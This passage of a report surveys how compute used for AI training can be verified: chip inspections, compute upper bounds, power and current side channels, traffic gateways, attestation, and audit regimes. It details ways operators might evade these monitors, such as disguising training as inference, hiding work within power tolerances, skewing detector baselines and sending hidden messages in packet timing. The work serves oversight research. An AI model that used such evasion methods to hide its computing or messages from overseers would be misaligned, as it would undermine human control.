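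Repairing a node can also remove evidence that an auditor needs. Suppose a replay doesn't match the log, and the developer blames a faulty GPU. The auditor can test that explanation by running the same step on the GPU and looking for similar errors, but if the developer replaced it months ago, the auditor can't tell a hardware error from a false log entry. A developer who wants to be believed should therefore set a suspect node aside, record its serial numbers, software versions and temperatures, and repeat the failed step before repairing anything. Ma and colleagues could do their experiments only because the cloud company had kept its defective nodes.

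Some companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit. Altenbernd and colleagues note that radiation errors, which are comparatively rare on the ground, may become more important there. Orbit would also largely remove the third grade of access. Inspectors could count the chips, trace the wiring and attach sealed instruments before launch, but afterwards they would have only logs and remote tests. Remote tests are a poor way to investigate radiation errors, because a chip works normally again after a passing bit flip. But the owner couldn't easily reach the machines either, so tampering after launch would also be harder.

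### How many chips an inspector has to see

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify about advanced AI. Chips are physical objects that people can count, while the report explains that methods for understanding the inside of a model are still too weak to prove much to another party.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early plan for inspecting chips in person. Governments would track specialised chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors would examine a random sample of them. They would check that each chip's serial number matched the records, read its log and look for signs of tampering. Owners who didn't want inspectors in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site.

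Inspectors can examine a small sample of chips if the forbidden run is large. As with spot checks of a log, if a run used 1% of the owner's chips, an inspector needs to examine about 230 for a 90% chance of finding one that took part, whether the owner has 100,000 or 10 million. Shavit's formula also allows for how long the run lasted and for chips that logged nothing useful. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 24,300 chip inspections a year to catch a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, within 30 days. They would need only 60 a year for a run about 400 times as large.

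Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of 10^25 operations. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the answer was about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had in 2021. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips in the world, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed 10 million.

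Inspectors can also count every chip at a site and install cameras to check that none is removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that governments could start doing this immediately. A less intrusive method would use servers in known places to measure how long each chip takes to reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. Inspectors would then know roughly where the chip is without a visit, but this method probably requires more secure chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a hidden building may be hard to find.

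### An upper bound on training compute

A count of chips gives an upper bound on the computing that they could have done:

operations ≤ N · F · u · t

Here N is the number of chips, F is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, u is the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips reach), and t is the time in seconds.

Suppose inspectors find 16,384 H100 GPUs, as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B, and know that they have been on the site for 54 days, or 4.67 million seconds. Shavit gives the peak speed of an H100 as 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips never fell below it,

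16,384 × 10^15 × 1 × 4.67 × 10^6 ≈ 7.6 × 10^25 operations

Real training runs are much less efficient. Meta reported a utilisation of about 40% for Llama 3, which would reduce the total to about 3.1 × 10^25. That is a reasonable estimate for an honest company, but an inspector who wants to rule something out has to assume 100% utilisation.

In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By this calculation, the site could not have reached that threshold in 54 days. But if the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, as NVIDIA's earlier A100 is, the bound rises to 1.5 × 10^26, and the inspectors can no longer rule out such a run. They would need to know which number format the chips used, which they can't learn by counting chips.

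The bound becomes more useful if inspectors subtract the work they have already verified. If replay and other checks account for 90% of the chip-hours, the remaining 10% could have supplied at most 7.6 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. By Shavit's figures, that is still three times what Google needed for PaLM. The bound also covers only one site. Several smaller sites can share a training run, so Scher and Thiergart warn that monitors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

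### What a power reading implies

Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies, where the chip stores them and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A power meter therefore doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the number of operations than a count of chips does.

Suppose a machine can do 200 units of 16-bit work in a day, and its operator declares 100. Each declared unit could legitimately use between 1 and 2 joules, so the inspector has to accept a reading of up to 200 joules. The operator arranges the declared work to use only 1 joule per unit, which leaves 100 joules and half the day for undeclared work. In 8-bit arithmetic the machine works twice as fast and uses half a joule per unit, so the operator can hide 200 units of 8-bit work, as many units as the machine could do in a full day of 16-bit work,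 and the meter will still read 200 joules.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the real ranges on A100 GPUs. They express hidden work as a multiple of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work of 1.16 times that amount. An operator may be unable to reach this theoretical limit, but the researchers also found a way of scheduling the work that hid at least 0.41 times that amount. If the inspector can repeat the declared work under the same conditions and has every other advantage they considered, the limit falls to 0.059. Applied to the 16,384 H100s, even that limit would leave room for about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, more than PaLM needed. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of how much computing took place.

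### Recognising training by its current

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200 GPU and recorded its current in five-second stretches. The GPU ran training and inference for 17 open-weight models, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier trained on some of the recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in current when the software updates the weights, because that step depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

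They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise against a detector trained on the others. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small LoRA updates with ordinary inference, and the detector caught it only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for the dip raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

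An operator can invent a disguise that no detector has been trained to recognise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector trained only on permitted work, which raises an alarm at anything else. In a November 2026 test on one H200, the GPU switched between declared inference and hidden training that lasted from five seconds to four minutes at a time. The detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Across 16,384 GPUs, the same rate would mean about 1,900 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a much stricter alarm rule or a way of combining the signals.

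The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record some of that work, the detector raises constant alarms, so they will notice the mistake. A dishonest recording that includes training is more dangerous because the detector can still seem to work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the recorded stretches exceeded it. When just 18 of 358 stretches were training, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed every case in which training was disguised by running inference alongside it. The detector still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with that would have thought it was working. To prevent this, the inspector would need to control the software during the recording as well as stand beside the GPU, because a server looks the same whatever it is running.

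Inspectors may have only one power meter for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied this case in simulation. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so the researchers used a sonar method for tracking a tone whose frequency changes. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using only two meter readings a second.

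The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, a model trained with this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computing to learn equally well. However, other programs can have a rhythm similar to the one the method detects. The power data came from a mathematical model, so the detection rates need to be tested in a real data centre. The two studies with current probes are more realistic in this respect, but each used a single GPU, and Kimpson tested only a small model with 168 million weights.

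### What network traffic implies

Traffic between chips can show whether they are able to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to everything else. A complete set of gradients for a model like Llama 3 405B is 810 gigabytes, which would take 1.8 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection at every training step. The same connection could carry about 600,000 tokens of chatbot output a second, even if each token came with 200 bytes of packaging. The limit would make large-scale training impractical while allowing text inference. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limit will work less well as developers learn to train over slower connections. Inspectors would also have to check that no extra cables join the groups.

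Traffic at the edge of the site shows what data went in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a gateway that publishes a fingerprint, or commitment, for all of this traffic. An inspector can later pick some of the fingerprints and ask the operator for the matching data, which a secure facility then checks against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. The gateway also rewrites parts of each data packet and changes its timing, because an operator could use either to send out a hidden message.

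Nobody has built the gateway yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a demonstration would take a small team a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a secret run out through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't stop the run itself. An employee could still carry the results out on a drive, and the design assumes that somebody is guarding the building.

### Do inspectors need to be there?

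*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The last three need no new technology, but nobody knows how effective they would be. The first three can probably be evaded until researchers make considerable progress. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. For example, inspectors can count chips and trace cables without needing a new kind of chip.

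A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes this furthest. It would require countries to accept continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters use their chips. If no available method could show that the chips were not doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This avoids the hardest measurement problem, since verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is computing. The proposal cites the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent.

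The argument against on-site inspection is that attestation and remote replay already answer most of the questions about a run. Without anyone entering the building, replay can test whether a log entry is true, and attestation can show which software a machine loaded. A person could not do either by looking at the server. Remote checks can also run every day on thousands of machines. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before governments can rely on it. It considers the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 the most relevant existing system, because the protection is on the accelerator itself. A more basic problem is that whoever holds the hardware may be able to undermine its attestations.

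Companies also have good reasons to object to visits. Inspectors cost money, and they may see equipment layouts and other trade secrets. A probe that can recognise training might also help someone steal a model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A slower probe might reduce this risk, and their detector worked nearly as well when they kept only one in 256 of the readings. Cankaya and colleagues protect the operator by giving the inspector only fingerprints and letting the operator see everything the inspector receives. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power, and they would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

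Whether an outsider needs to visit seems to depend on what they suspect. Remote methods should usually be enough for a customer who doubts an answer or a regulator who doubts one entry in a log. They can't settle whether the owner has altered the machines or left some off the list. Even remote methods usually need somebody to visit once to install and seal the instruments, then return without warning to check the seals.

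### What a visit can't show

An inspector who arrives after a run has ended will find no trace of it on the machine if the operator has erased the memory and the drives. A healthy chip used last month to train a forbidden model is physically the same as one used to forecast the weather. The inspector can show that the chips could have done the work, and may infer from old power readings that they did something, but cannot tell from either which data the run used or what the model learned. The inspector also cannot detect copies of the weights that somebody has already taken elsewhere.

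To make sure that runs leave traces, Shavit proposed built-in software that would pause the chip at random moments and save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. In Shavit's example, a chip would save a fingerprint about once every ten days, so it would have a 5% chance of having saved nothing after 30 days of training. The operator would have to keep the full training records and show which run had produced each fingerprint. By 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, many without the security features this plan requires.

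Transient bit flips are also hard to investigate afterwards. Once the program has overwritten the wrong value, investigators can find the error only by comparing the run with another copy of the calculation, and the comparison won't show whether a cosmic ray caused it.

### What auditors may inspect today

Most AI audits don't involve the machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI assurance levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies:

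| Level | Access to runs and machines | Estimated cost | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Use of the models over the internet, and the company's statements about training | $300,000–600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs and records of computing use | $1 million or more | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs, training data and continuous monitoring of computing use | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult |
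| AAL-4 | Inspections of facilities at short notice and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible |

An auditor at the first two levels could miss a training run that the company didn't disclose. At the third, the auditor should catch a large undisclosed run if the records of computing use are good enough. Only the fourth level is meant to withstand a company that tampers with its hardware, and inspections of buildings are listed only at that level. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year would be small compared with the cost of a large cluster.

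Legal rights of access also focus on documents and models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models (Article 91). If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means (Article 92). It can fine companies that refuse. Neither article gives it an explicit right to enter a data centre, though a demand for information could presumably cover the log of a training run.

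Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. An annual audit may come many months after a run has ended. By then engineers may have repaired the faulty nodes and deleted most of the checkpoints, so the auditor will depend on whatever the company kept.

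In the US Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to the news site Transformer (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Evaluators who work at a company could ask about a run while it is still going on, which an annual auditor can't do. But many AI companies rent their computers, so an evaluator in the developer's office may be far from the machines and may need another company's permission to see them.
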